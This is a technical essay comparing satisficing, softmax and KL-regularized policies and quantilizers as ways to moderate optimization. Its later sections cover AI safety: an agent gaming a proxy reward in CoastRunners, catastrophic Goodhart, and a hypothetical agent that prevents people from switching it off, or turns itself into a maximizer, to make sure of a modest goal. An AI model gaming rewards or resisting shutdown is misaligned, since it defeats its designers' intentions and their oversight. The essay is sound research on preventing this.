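A designer can put the target in the policy instead of the reward, as in softsatisficing, the variant that takes its aspiration level from a learning rule called risk-sensitive satisficing (RS). *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* defines an action's RS score as the number of times the agent has tried it, multiplied by the difference between its average reward and the target. Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent follows RS with a fixed target.

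RS multiplies the amount by which an action's average exceeds or falls short of the target by the number of times the action has been tried. It therefore favours less-tried actions when none meets the target and more-tried actions when several do. With a target of 0.3, an action that has averaged 0.4 over seven tries scores 7 × 0.1 = 0.7, while one that has averaged 0.6 over two tries scores 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so RS chooses the first. A satisficing rule can therefore prefer an option with a lower average because the agent has more evidence that it is good enough.

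Kamiya (2022), in *Softsatisficing*, derives a random version. While every action falls short of the target S, RS ends up spreading its choices in inverse proportion to the shortfalls, and Softsatisficing uses those proportions as probabilities:

π(a) ∝ 1 / (S − r(a)) = exp(−ln(S − r(a)))

The right-hand side is a softmax in which −ln(S − r) replaces βr. If an action meets the target, the agent takes it with probability one. Kamiya assumes that at most one action meets the target, so the rule does not cover the choice among several acceptable actions.

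Among the five actions, the best one has a probability of 26% when S is 10, 44% when S is 5 and 84% when S is 4.1. With S = 5, the odds of choosing 4 over 3 are 2 to 1, while the odds of choosing 1 over 0 are only 1.25 to 1. A plain softmax would give both pairs the same odds. If S stays at 5 and every reward rises by one point, the best action reaches the target and the agent always takes it. S therefore works as an aspiration level should, unlike β.

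But a target does not always make the agent moderate. If the action worth 10 becomes available while S is 5, the agent always takes it, because no other action meets the target.

The gradation in Softsatisficing applies only below the target, so an agent can favour better options by degrees while none is good enough and stop doing so once one is. Kamiya compares the gradation to an athlete's training, where someone close to a personal best makes small adjustments to their form and someone far from a world record considers larger changes.

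Shinriki and colleagues compared the rules in 1,000 simulations of problems with eight actions that paid either 0 or 1. They measured regret, the total expected reward an agent loses by not always taking the best action. When the target was halfway between the values of the best and second-best actions, RS and Softsatisficing had less regret than SAT-UCB+, another satisficing rule. When the target was 1, RS and Softsatisficing kept exploring and their regret grew linearly. In this case, a version of RS that lowered its target in response to the evidence did better than SAT-UCB+. This fits Simon's idea that an agent's target should fall when it finds nothing satisfactory.

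Neither target left the agent with more than one acceptable action, so the comparison does not test how the rules treat options better than good enough. An earlier simulation in Kamiya's thesis comes closer to doing so. It had nine actions, which paid off with probabilities from 10% to 90%. With a target of 0.5, RS settled on actions that met the target. Its regret after 1,000 trials was about half as large as with an unreachable target of 1, although it took the best action about equally often in both cases. Softsatisficing performed about as well as RS.

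### Is favouring better options compatible with moderation?

A defender of the softmax can answer that an agent may favour better options and still be moderate. At β = ln 2, the softmax takes the best of the five actions only about half the time. *Multinomial Logit Processes and Preference Discovery* (2023), which derives softmax choice from axioms about behaviour, calls it "softmaximization". The defender could accept that word but deny that such a soft form of maximization deserves the critic's suspicion.

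The reply succeeds against the argument as the critic states it. Simon's seller satisfices but still favours the better offer, and a pure maximizer isn't strictly monotone, so a preference for better options cannot distinguish satisficers from maximizers. A better test is whether the agent gives anything up to get an option that is better than good enough. The seller takes the higher of two offers in hand but does not turn down an acceptable offer to wait for a higher one.

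A KL-regularized policy gives up closeness to the reference in exchange for higher reward. The softmax at β = ln 2 diverges from the uniform reference by 0.53 bits. Suppose rewards of 2 or more are good enough. About 0.33 bits of the divergence come from raising the chance of an acceptable action from 60% to 90%. Another 0.19 bits come from favouring the better acceptable actions over the worse ones, which adds about 0.39 points to the mean reward. (The remaining 0.01 bits come from favouring the action worth 1 over the action worth 0.) A hard satisficer and a clipped tilt with τ = 2 give up no closeness for improvements among acceptable actions. The softmax gives up some closeness for these improvements at any threshold that leaves at least two acceptable actions with different rewards. By this test, it does not satisfice unless its reward is flat above some level.

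Whether the policy is moderate depends on how the designer sets β. With a fixed penalty, the moderation lasts only while the rewards stay close together, since a six-point lead raised the best action's probability from 52% to 97%. An agent with a KL budget also favours better options at every level, but no reward can raise the new action's probability above 54%. The defender is therefore right that a policy can favour better options by degrees and still be moderate. But the moderation comes from the budget, and an agent with a budget still uses all of it to get more reward, however good its options already are.

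## Whether the randomness is error, cost or restraint

The critic also claims that a softmax policy's moderation is only noise around maximization. In support of this claim, a maximizer that misjudges rewards in a particular way has exactly the same choice probabilities as a softmax policy. But an agent that weighs reward against the effort of gathering information can also have these probabilities, as can one that deliberately stays close to its usual behaviour.

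### Maximizing with noisy rewards

Suppose an agent wants the best action but sees each reward with an error. It adds an independent random number X_a/β to each reward r(a) and takes the action with the highest total. If each X_a follows the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance that X is at most x is exp(−exp(−x)), the agent chooses action a with probability

exp(β r(a)) / Σ_b exp(β r(b))

which is the Boltzmann policy.

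Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits the result to Holman and Marley and gives a short proof. A Gumbel number X equals −ln Y, where Y is an exponentially distributed waiting time with a mean of one. The action with the highest r(a) + X_a/β is therefore the one with the lowest Y_a / exp(β r(a)). This ratio is also an exponentially distributed waiting time, with rate exp(β r(a)). The chosen action is the one with the shortest wait, and each action's chance of being chosen is its share of the total rate. For the five actions at β = ln 2, the rates are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, so the best action is chosen with probability 16/31. The errors X_a/β have a standard deviation of about 1.85 points, nearly twice the gap between neighbouring actions.

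McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, reports the converse, that if the errors are independent and all have the same distribution, only Gumbel errors produce the softmax. Yellott shows that this holds with three or more options, but that other distributions can also produce it when there are only two. Normally distributed errors come close. With the same standard deviation, they would make the agent choose 4 over 3 about 65% of the time and 4 over 0 about 94% of the time, compared with 67% and 94% for the softmax.

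The result doesn't show that the noise is error. McFadden points out that one person who draws new preferences before every choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but different preferences, each choosing once. If 16 of 31 customers order the most popular dish, all 31 may be ordering what they like best. In that case, their choices look random only because the observer doesn't know each customer's preferences.

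The two readings imply different payoffs for the agent. With noise that averages zero, the highest total among the five actions is 4.95 on average. The agent gets 4.95 if the noise is part of what it wants, but if the noise is error, it expects 4.95 and gets 3.16. The difference of 1.79 is the option premium, which Pitis attributes to being able to choose and which the agent does not receive on the error reading.

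Noise can also be deliberate. A program that is given the exact rewards can sample from a softmax by adding Gumbel noise to each reward and choosing the option with the highest total, so the randomness in its choices is not error.

Noise alone produces only the plain Boltzmann policy. To reproduce the effect of a non-uniform π0, the agent must also add (1/β) ln π0(a) to each reward. At β = ln 2, this gives a familiar action with a reference probability of 90% a 3.17-point advantage over an unusual one with 10%. Because this advantage is a constant bias, a critic who calls the whole policy noisy maximization has to explain it by something other than noise.

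### Paying for information

An agent may choose at random because learning the rewards is costly. Matejka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, study an agent that doesn't know the payoffs of its options but can investigate them at a cost before choosing. The best strategy produces a generalized softmax that depends on the true payoffs and the agent's prior beliefs. If all options look alike in advance, the result is the ordinary softmax, as stated in an earlier version of the paper (McKay and Matejka, 2011).

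Models of rational inattention usually make the cost of attention proportional to the mutual information between the payoffs and the choice. This mutual information is the average KL divergence between the agent's choice probabilities given particular payoffs and its overall choice probabilities. The agent therefore solves the KL-regularized problem with its own average behaviour as π0.

Suppose five buttons give 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 points in an unknown order, and an agent loses one point for each bit of information it gets about the order. The best plan is the same as for the KL-regularized objective. It uses 0.53 bits on average and leaves an expected 2.63 points after the deduction, and the agent presses the buttons with the softmax probabilities for β = ln 2. The agent will often press a worse button, but it has judged that the information needed to avoid this would lose more points than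 it gained.

Adding a sixth button with a known reward distinguishes this agent from a noisy maximizer. If the reward is 2.5, the inattentive agent never presses the button, because investigating the others is worth 2.63. If the reward is 3, the agent presses it without investigating anything. A noisy maximizer that sees all six rewards with Gumbel errors would press the sixth button 15% of the time in the first case and 21% in the second.

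The figure of 2.63 works much like an aspiration level, since an agent that knows of an option above it has no reason to investigate further. But the agent has to calculate the figure from the price of information and the possible rewards, as the maximizer that accounts for search costs does.

### Updating on evidence

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the exponentially tilted policy as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

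Suppose each of the five actions succeeds with probability exp(β(r − 4)), which at β = ln 2 gives 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1. If someone draws an action from the uniform reference and we learn only that it succeeded, Bayes' rule gives each action its softmax probability, which is 16/31 for the action worth 4. The search that Ortega and colleagues describe samples from this posterior by drawing actions until one succeeds. Korbak and colleagues classify such filtering as one way to carry out the inference. Another is variational inference, which trains a model on the KL-regularized objective to find the policy with the least divergence from the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that it is mathematically the same as the standard justification for variational inference.

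On this reading, the aim is to match the tilt, so at β = ln 2 an agent that always takes the best of the five actions has an error of 0.95 bits. Korbak and colleagues defend this aim for language models. They would not want a model that produced only one text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and that text really were the best. On this view, the policy's spread is restraint that the designer wants.

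They also argue that the penalty accounts for the success of KL-regularized training. Maximizing reward without the penalty makes a model's output degenerate, and some methods that minimize divergence from a target work well even though they aren't reinforcement learning. This is a reason to value the penalty, but it doesn't show whether the resulting policy satisfices.

The Bayesian reading fits satisficing equally well. If the evidence is that an option is acceptable, the posterior is π0 restricted to acceptable options, which is the hard satisficer's policy. Korbak and colleagues use such a posterior for a dialogue system that must never swear but may otherwise behave normally. Bayes' rule doesn't determine β either. Doubling β squares each probability of success, as if the agent had observed two independent successes instead of one. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge their perspective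 currently gives little guidance on choosing such settings.

### An objective for every policy

Softmax choices exactly maximize the KL-regularized objective, so they contain no error by that standard. This is weak evidence about the agent, because, as Ortega and colleagues remark in a footnote, "given any policy, one can always engineer" an objective that the policy optimizes.

A recipe for this follows from the formula for the tilt. Take any policy p that gives positive probability to the same actions as π0, and define a new reward

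r′(a) = (1/β) ln(p(a) / π0(a))

Tilting π0 by r′ gives p, so p is the unique maximizer of the KL-regularized objective with r′ in place of r. An agent that takes the best of three draws therefore maximizes an objective of this kind. A hard satisficer does too, with r′ equal to zero for acceptable actions and minus infinity for the rest.

The claim has more empirical content if a researcher fixes the objective before seeing the choices. The researcher could measure rewards in dollars, estimate β and π0 from some choices, and predict others. If all five rewards double, the objective with β = ln 2 predicts that the best action's share will rise from 52% to 75%. An agent that takes the best of three draws would still choose that action 49% of the time.

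### The regress

The agent itself may or may not optimize this objective. If the KL term represents the effort of deliberation, an agent that explicitly weighs reward against that effort faces the same regress as a maximizer that accounts for its search effort.

Ortega and colleagues add that each new problem in the regress is typically harder than the one before. Even with five known rewards, a maximizer only has to find the largest, while an agent that calculates its own softmax policy has to compute five exponentials, add them up and make a random draw. Ortega and Braun call it paradoxical that an agent with limited resources has to solve a more complex problem than one without limits.

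Their answer is the interrupted search described earlier, in which the agent cannot reason about its constraints. Ortega and colleagues formalize this as a game in which nature secretly chooses a penalty and reveals it only when deliberation ends.

This answer avoids the regress, but much of the critic's case then holds, because the agent is a maximizer that falls short. Ortega and Braun also depart from their own answer when they let an agent stop because further draws no longer seem worth the effort, since that judgment takes effort too.

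The regress doesn't affect a KL penalty used for restraint. A designer may want a policy to stay near π0 because the existing behaviour is valuable or safe. The penalty is then unrelated to the effort of thinking, and the designer can work out the policy in advance.

### Choices and processes

Simon and Gigerenzer object to recasting satisficing as constrained optimization, even when both predict the same choices. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a theory's assumptions need not be realistic as long as its predictions are accurate enough. By that standard, an economist can treat people as if they were optimizing. Artinger and colleagues, who include Gigerenzer, reply that Simon wanted to model how agents actually decide as well as what they choose, including in situations that violate the assumptions of optimization theory.

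Their example of used-car dealers shows what a model of outcomes can miss. An economic equilibrium model fitted the average price and the spread of prices across the market, but it did not predict how dealers changed their prices over time. The rule of starting high and cutting the price at fixed intervals did predict those changes. It also explains why two nearly identical cars at one dealership can have different prices, since the dealer has already cut the price of the one that has been there longer.

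Simon also rejected the error interpretation, writing in 1985 that "bounded rationality is not irrationality". His satisficer uses a procedure suited to its limits, which need not be a failed attempt to find the best option.

Yellott defines two theories as equivalent for a given kind of experiment if no possible result would let us reject one in favour of the other. For a single choice among the five actions, noisy evaluation, information costs and restraint are equivalent in this sense, because all three can produce the same softmax probabilities. If satisficing means using a "good enough" standard to decide, it is a property of the decision process, and final choices are only evidence about that process.

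### Tests that separate the accounts

The accounts make different predictions when something about the decision changes. In the table, the first three agents start with the same softmax policy over the five buttons, and the fourth is a hard satisficer with τ = 2. Each entry is the chance of choosing the best button.

| Change | Noisy evaluation | Information cost | Restraint | Hard satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
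| None | 52% | 52% | 52% | 33% |
| Information costs half as much | 52% | 75% | 52% | 33% |
| All rewards are visible | 100% | 100% | 52% | 33% |
| Same buttons, after 100 choices | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 52% | 33% |

Making deliberation easier distinguishes noise from information cost only if the size of the errors is fixed. If people misjudge rewards because the task is difficult, an easier task will also reduce their errors. Showing people the rewards is a better test of restraint, because a restrained agent already knew them and has no reason to change its behavior.

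In the last row, the agents remember what they have learned. The noisy evaluator averages its 100 estimates of each reward, which reduces the standard deviation of its errors from 1.85 to about 0.19. The inattentive agent can use the same information for all 100 choices, so acquiring much more information is worthwhile. The restrained agent keeps choosing at random. The satisficer repeats the first acceptable action it found, which is the best action a third of the time.

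More time helps a maximizer that would otherwise be interrupted. If it can make six draws instead of three, its chance of finding the best action rises from 49% to 74%. A satisficer that has already found an acceptable action doesn't use the extra time.

One could also wait until the agent has settled on the action worth 3, then reveal one worth 4 and offer a free exchange. A maximizer that had missed or misjudged the better action would accept. The restrained agent would accept only two times out of three if π0 favours neither action. A strict satisficer would see no need to switch, but Simon's house seller takes the higher of two offers in hand. So accepting the exchange is compatible with satisficing, but regularly refusing it would be hard to explain as error.

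Smaller menus provide another test. In *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, Caplin and Dean (2011) study a satisficer that searches in a random order, like the bookshop customer described earlier. When no option on the menu is acceptable, it examines them all and always takes the best. With τ = 2 and only the actions worth 0 and 1 available, it always takes the action worth 1, while a softmax agent at β = ln 2 does so two times out of three.

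### An experiment on search and satisficing

*Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) tested whether people miss the best option because they stop searching early or because they misjudge the options. Students at New York University chose among sums of money written out as additions and subtractions. Each menu had 10, 20 or 40 options, and each option involved three or seven operations. The sums averaged about $4 but could be as high as $35.

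In the first experiment, 22 students made 657 choices without a time limit. They missed the best option almost 38% of the time and lost an average of $3.12 per round, or 17% of the highest amount available.

The second experiment recorded how 76 students' choices developed across 1,066 menus. The students could change their selection at any time within two minutes. They earned money for whatever they had selected at a random moment, revealed only afterwards, so it was in their interest to always have selected the best option they had found so far. Caplin and colleagues could therefore see which options people passed over and which ones made them stop.

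When students switched, they usually switched to a larger sum. For almost 70% of them, more than 90% of their selections fitted this pattern, as expected if they evaluated options one at a time and kept the best so far. Caplin and colleagues then estimated the level at which students stopped searching in each type of menu. A rule of stopping above that level and continuing below it described about 86% of decisions with the simpler sums and 78% with the harder ones, compared with 50% for stopping at random.

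They found no evidence that students searched for a fixed time. Students who found a large sum with their first selection stopped quickly, and those who switched most often took much longer. This is evidence against describing these students as interrupted maximizers.

The noise account did worse. Caplin and colleagues fitted a model in which people examine every option but misjudge each value by a random amount drawn from an extreme value distribution, the family that includes the Gumbel. This model treats the softmax as noisy maximization, with a separate β for each type of menu. The table compares the model's predictions with how often students in the second experiment missed the best option.

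| Options | Operations | Estimated stopping level | Students missed the best | Noise model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | $9.54 | 11% | 8% |
| 10 | 7 | $6.36 | 47% | 32% |
| 20 | 3 | $11.18 | 26% | 20% |
| 20 | 7 | $9.95 | 59% | 38% |
| 40 | 3 | $15.54 | 38% | 25% |
| 40 | 7 | $10.84 | 81% | 44% |

The model predicted too few failures in every case, even though it required very large errors, with a standard deviation of $7.25 for 40 of the hardest sums. Errors of this size should also have made students switch to smaller sums more often than they did. Early stopping offers a simple explanation for the extra failures, because someone who never looks at the best option will miss it however much better it is.

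Both models in the comparison include noise. To estimate the satisficing model's stopping levels, Caplin and colleagues assumed that each student's level varied randomly at every decision, with a standard deviation of $1. They also judged the satisficing model by its fit to decisions about stopping and the noise model mainly by its predictions of failure, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing. They rejected noisy evaluation of a whole menu, but did not test a softmax that comes from rational inattention or deliberate restraint.

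Caplin and colleagues did test another explanation, in which people choose the best stopping level given the effort of examining each option. It correctly predicts lower levels for harder sums. But it also predicts that the level won't depend on the number of options, and the estimated levels rose with that number. In the second experiment, the level should have fallen over time because later selections were less likely to count. Allowing for this did not improve the fit. With a falling level, 32% of comparisons contradicted the model, compared with 24% for a fixed level. Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students may have been satisficing for Simon's reason, using a rule of thumb that works adequately in many settings.

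Other studies of search have mixed results. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure. People were good at picking the best item they had seen, and their rule for when to stop searching combined features of optimal search and satisficing. Artinger and colleagues also report later experiments in which people came close to the optimal stopping rule once they could learn from experience.

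Browsing records allow a similar test outside the laboratory. In lecture notes titled *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, Dean (2017) predicts that a satisficer will choose the last item it looked at, unless it has looked at everything, and will be more likely to stop when the best item so far is more valuable. If people evaluated every item with independent errors, being viewed last would not make an item more likely to be chosen.

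## What each rule guarantees when the reward is wrong

People who build AI systems want moderation mainly because the reward may be wrong. They can rarely write down everything they care about, so they give the agent a proxy reward, which may match their wishes for ordinary behaviour but not for extreme behaviour. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It maximized its score by circling tightly to hit one boost repeatedly, and never finished the race.

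*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed proxy causes catastrophe, whereas random or simple behaviour is safe. Great harm takes competence; a robot with an untrained controller, for example, just falls over. The paper also proves that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

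Calling the softmax a satisficer does not show that it is safe, even if satisficing is, because each rule limits something different.

### Quantilizers and their bound

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2016 as a limited optimizer. It ranks actions by proxy reward and samples from π0 restricted to its top fraction q. At q = 1 it follows π0, and as q approaches zero it takes the action with the highest proxy reward among those with positive probability under π0. If the cut-off falls partway through an action's probability, the quantilizer includes only enough of that probability to reach q. On the five actions with q = 1/2, it takes the actions worth 4 and 3 with probability 2/5 each and the action worth 2 with probability 1/5. If several actions tie at the cut-off, the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the remaining probability among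 them in proportion to their probabilities under π0.

With q = 3/5, the quantilizer takes the actions worth 2, 3 and 4 with probability one third each, as does a hard satisficer with τ = 2. If every reward falls by 2, the satisficer accepts only the best action, but the quantilizer's choices stay the same because q is a share of the reference policy rather than a level of reward.

The appeal of the quantilizer is a guarantee about costs that the proxy leaves out. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, the amount by which the proxy overstates its true reward. Restricting π0 to its top fraction q multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. If no hidden cost is negative, then

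E_Q[c] = Σ_a Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ_a (π0(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) E_π0[c]

where Q is the quantilizer's policy. With q = 1/10, the expected hidden cost is therefore at most ten times what it is under π0. A single action may be disastrous, provided π0 takes it rarely enough. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten one.

The assumption about negative costs matters. A negative hidden cost is a benefit that the proxy misses, and a quantilizer may drop the actions that provide it. Suppose the hidden benefit of an action is never more than b. Adding b to every cost makes them all non-negative, and the same argument then gives a bound of

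(1/q) E_π0[c] + b (1 − q)/q

as Carey proves. With q = 1/10, the possible loss of hidden benefits adds 9b. If neither benefits nor costs have a limit, only copying π0 keeps a guarantee. And if each action's hidden cost has a limit but its hidden benefit does not, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing the proxy or copying π0, never from a quantilizer in between.

### Comparing the rules on five actions

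The proof uses only the fact that the quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under π0. It also works for any other policy π if we replace 1/q with M, the largest value of π(a)/π0(a). If we know only the expected hidden cost under π0, all of it could come from the action with the largest ratio, and the expected cost under π would then be exactly M times as large.

M is 5/3 for the quantilizer with q = 3/5 and (16/31)/(1/5) = 80/31, or about 2.6, for the softmax policy at β = ln 2. In the following table, one action's true reward is 3 points lower than its proxy reward. The last two columns give the mean true reward when that action is the one with proxy reward 4 and when it is the one with proxy reward 2.

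| Policy | Mean proxy reward | Largest ratio M | True reward, cost on the action worth 4 | True reward, cost on the action worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (uniform) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Clipped tilt, τ = 2, β = ln 2 | 2.53 | 1.33 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Quantilizer, q = 3/5 | 3.00 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Softmax, β = ln 2 | 3.16 | 2.58 | 1.61 | 2.77 |
| Always the best action | 4.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

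The quantilizer does best when the error is at the top of the scale, where designers fear it most. When the error is in the middle, the quantilizer scores 0.77 points lower than the softmax because of its caution.

How far to raise β also depends on where the error is. The derivative of the mean true reward with respect to β equals the covariance, under the current policy, between true reward and proxy reward, so raising β helps as long as this covariance is positive. With the hidden cost on the action worth 4, the mean true reward climbs from 1.40 at β = 0 to about 1.62 at β = 0.56, then falls towards 1. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which true reward has at most one turning point as optimization grows stronger, so it can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

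### Two limits on departure from the reference

Quantilizers and exponential tilts both maximize expected proxy reward while limiting how far the policy can move from π0. A quantilizer caps each action's probability at 1/q times its probability under π0. It raises the action with the highest proxy reward to its cap, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. An exponential tilt maximizes the same reward under a limit on the KL divergence from π0. Neither problem includes a threshold for a good enough reward, so neither rule needs an aspiration level.

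Taylor's optimality result follows from the first of these facts. When hidden costs are non-negative and we know only the mean cost under π0, the true reward that a policy guarantees is its mean proxy reward minus M times that mean cost. For any M, a quantilizer has the highest mean proxy reward, so some quantilizer always has the best guarantee.

Both limits cap Rényi divergences, a family indexed by a number called the order. The divergence becomes KL as the order approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest ratio as the order goes to infinity. It never falls as the order rises, so a cap on the ratio also caps the KL divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this family to study wrong rewards.

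The reverse does not hold, because a policy with a small KL divergence from π0 can still make a rare action far more likely. Suppose π0 takes some action one time in a million, and a new policy takes it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like π0. The KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, but the action is 10,000 times as likely. If that action has a hidden cost of a million points and no other action has a hidden cost, the expected cost rises from 1 to 10,000. A quantilizer with the same divergence has q of about 0.92, so its expected cost could not exceed 1.09.

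At a given mean reward, the softmax stays closer to the base distribution as measured by KL divergence, while the quantilizer stays closer as measured by the largest probability ratio. On the five actions, the softmax at β = 0.57 matches the mean reward of the quantilizer with q = 3/5 at about half the KL divergence, but its largest ratio is 2.30 instead of 1.67.

### When very high rewards are not rare enough

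With infinitely many possible actions, a tilt may not even exist. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call the distribution of reward under π0 heavy-tailed if exp(tx) P(r > x) goes to infinity with x for every t > 0. In other words, the chance of a very high reward shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Since exp(βr) is at least exp(βx) whenever r is above x,

Z = E_π0[exp(β r)] ≥ exp(βx) P(r > x)

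for every x. Under a heavy tail the right-hand side grows without limit, so Z is infinite for every β above zero and no tilt exists. An exponential tail is the borderline case. If P(r > x) = exp(−x), Z is finite only for β below 1.

The clipped tilt avoids this problem because capping the reward at τ keeps Z at or below exp(βτ). If A is the set of actions with reward at least τ, Z is also at least exp(βτ) π0(A), so no action becomes more than 1/π0(A) times as likely as under π0. The clipped tilt therefore satisfies the quantilizer's bound at every β, with π0(A) in place of q.

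The rewards of a finite set of actions cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but Kwa and colleagues point out that they can follow a heavy-tailed distribution over a wide range. Their main theorem is that if reward is heavy-tailed under π0, some policy has an arbitrarily high mean reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from π0.

The proof takes rewards above some threshold t and raises their total probability to a constant divided by t. As an example, suppose π0 has a mean reward of 1.5 and exceeds any x above 1 with probability 1/x³. Let the constant be 10:

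| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t under π0 | New chance | New mean reward | KL divergence (nats) | Order-2 Rényi divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0003 | 18.4 |

The policy in the bottom row behaves like π0 in all but one case in 100,000, yet its mean proxy reward is eleven times as high. If those rare rewards come from errors in the proxy and true reward has a light tail, mean true reward stays close to its value under π0. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but they note that whether training finds one depends on the training process.

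Light tails give a much better result if the error is also independent of the true reward. Write the proxy as V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. Because exp(β(V + X)) = exp(βV) exp(βX), the tilt adjusts V and X separately, and V ends up distributed as it would be if the agent had been given the true reward. The error uses up some of the KL divergence but does no other harm. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V has no upper limit, its mean grows without limit as the KL penalty goes to zero.

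Hard satisficing has the same problem. Kwa and colleagues also study π0 restricted to actions whose proxy reward is above a threshold, which they say could model a satisficer that takes random acceptable actions. If the error is independent of true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the mean true reward returns to its value under π0 as the threshold rises, because nearly every action that passes a very high threshold does so through error. The threshold protects against this only when it is low enough for ordinary actions to meet.

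Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with two reward models, and used one of the two, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. They also searched for sequences that Starling scored as highly as possible. Using the best one 1% of the time would raise the mean reward by only about 0.02, at a large divergence of 13 nats.

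These tests do not show that a KL penalty is enough, because real errors are probably not independent of true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of true reward and has a light tail. True reward V is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. As the threshold rises, almost every action that passes has a V of at most 1 and scores high because of error. They suspect that similar dependence explains why other researchers saw true quality fall under strong optimization even though reward models seem light-tailed.

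Bounding the reward prevents the catastrophe but can introduce another error. A trading agent whose reward stops rising at some profit has no incentive to pursue the rare large gains that may make up most of its returns.

Zhang and colleagues replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence of higher order. In the table above, the order-2 divergence rises from 11.5 to 18.4 nats while the KL divergence falls almost to zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that a policy with an order-2 divergence of D from π0 has a mean reward of at most √(E_π0[r²] exp(D)), which is finite whenever the mean squared reward under π0 is. Zhang and colleagues prove related bounds for a family of distributions that includes some heavy tails. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on reward models, higher-order penalties restrained extreme rewards better than KL did and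 kept the proxy closer to the true reward. KL penalties still lack a comparable guarantee for heavy-tailed rewards. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for learning with a wrong reward model, but assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

### Quantilizers in practice

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recorded human play as the reference. In Mountain Car, the proxy rewarded the car for being far to the right rather than finishing quickly. In Hopper, it rewarded a robot for leaning forward rather than moving forward and staying up. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, and the true reward subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers.

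Agents trained to maximize the proxy exploited it in all three tasks and did worse on true reward than the quantilizers. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly outperformed plain imitation of the human players in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. The Video Pinball result is disappointing for the theory because that was the only task to which the guarantee applied. However, the guarantee is for an exact quantilizer, and the trained agents only approximated one from a limited number of recordings.

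The bound is also only as good as π0. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers using a model trained on human writing as the reference, drawing n outputs from it and keeping the best. This makes no output more than n times as likely, so the quantilizer's bound holds with q = 1/n. But the selection achieved grows only as the logarithm of n. Stronger selection also favours outputs that are rare under π0, such as those the model produces when playing the part of a deceptive AI.

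The guarantee requires only that the average hidden harm under π0 be finite, although a reader's comment there says it requires a limit on each action's hidden harm. The average is hard to check when it depends on disasters too rare to appear in any sample.

Long tasks raise another difficulty because an agent that quantilizes each step separately can make a sequence of n steps (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as under π0. For ten steps at q = 1/10, that is a factor of ten billion. Carey instead treats a whole policy for playing the game as one action.

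### A modest goal can still lead to extreme actions

An aspiration level alone guarantees very little, because an extreme option with a high proxy reward always meets it. The hard satisficer has a bound on hidden cost because it draws from π0. An agent that met the same level but examined drastic plans first would have no such bound.

Ordinary goals can also call for drastic steps when the agent must be almost certain of reaching them. Suppose an agent needs only 100 paperclips but accepts only plans with at least a 99.99% chance of getting them. Ordinary plans might succeed 95% of the time, because a supplier can fail or someone may switch the agent off. Acceptable plans must remove such risks, perhaps by preventing anyone from interfering. If these plans make up one in 10,000 of those π0 would produce, the hard satisficer's bound allows an expected hidden cost up to 10,000 times the reference's.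 An agent that can modify itself might even meet its standard most reliably by becoming a maximizer.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a more general reason for doubt. Their example is a simplified Pac-Man game with three possible endings. Pac-Man can die at once, or survive and then reach either a cherry or an apple. Assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the endings in each of the six possible ways, and compare how often different agents survive:

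| Utility of dying | Number of assignments | Maximizer survives | Boltzmann agent (β = 1) survives | Satisficer (τ = 3) survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 2 | 100% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 0.7% | 50% |

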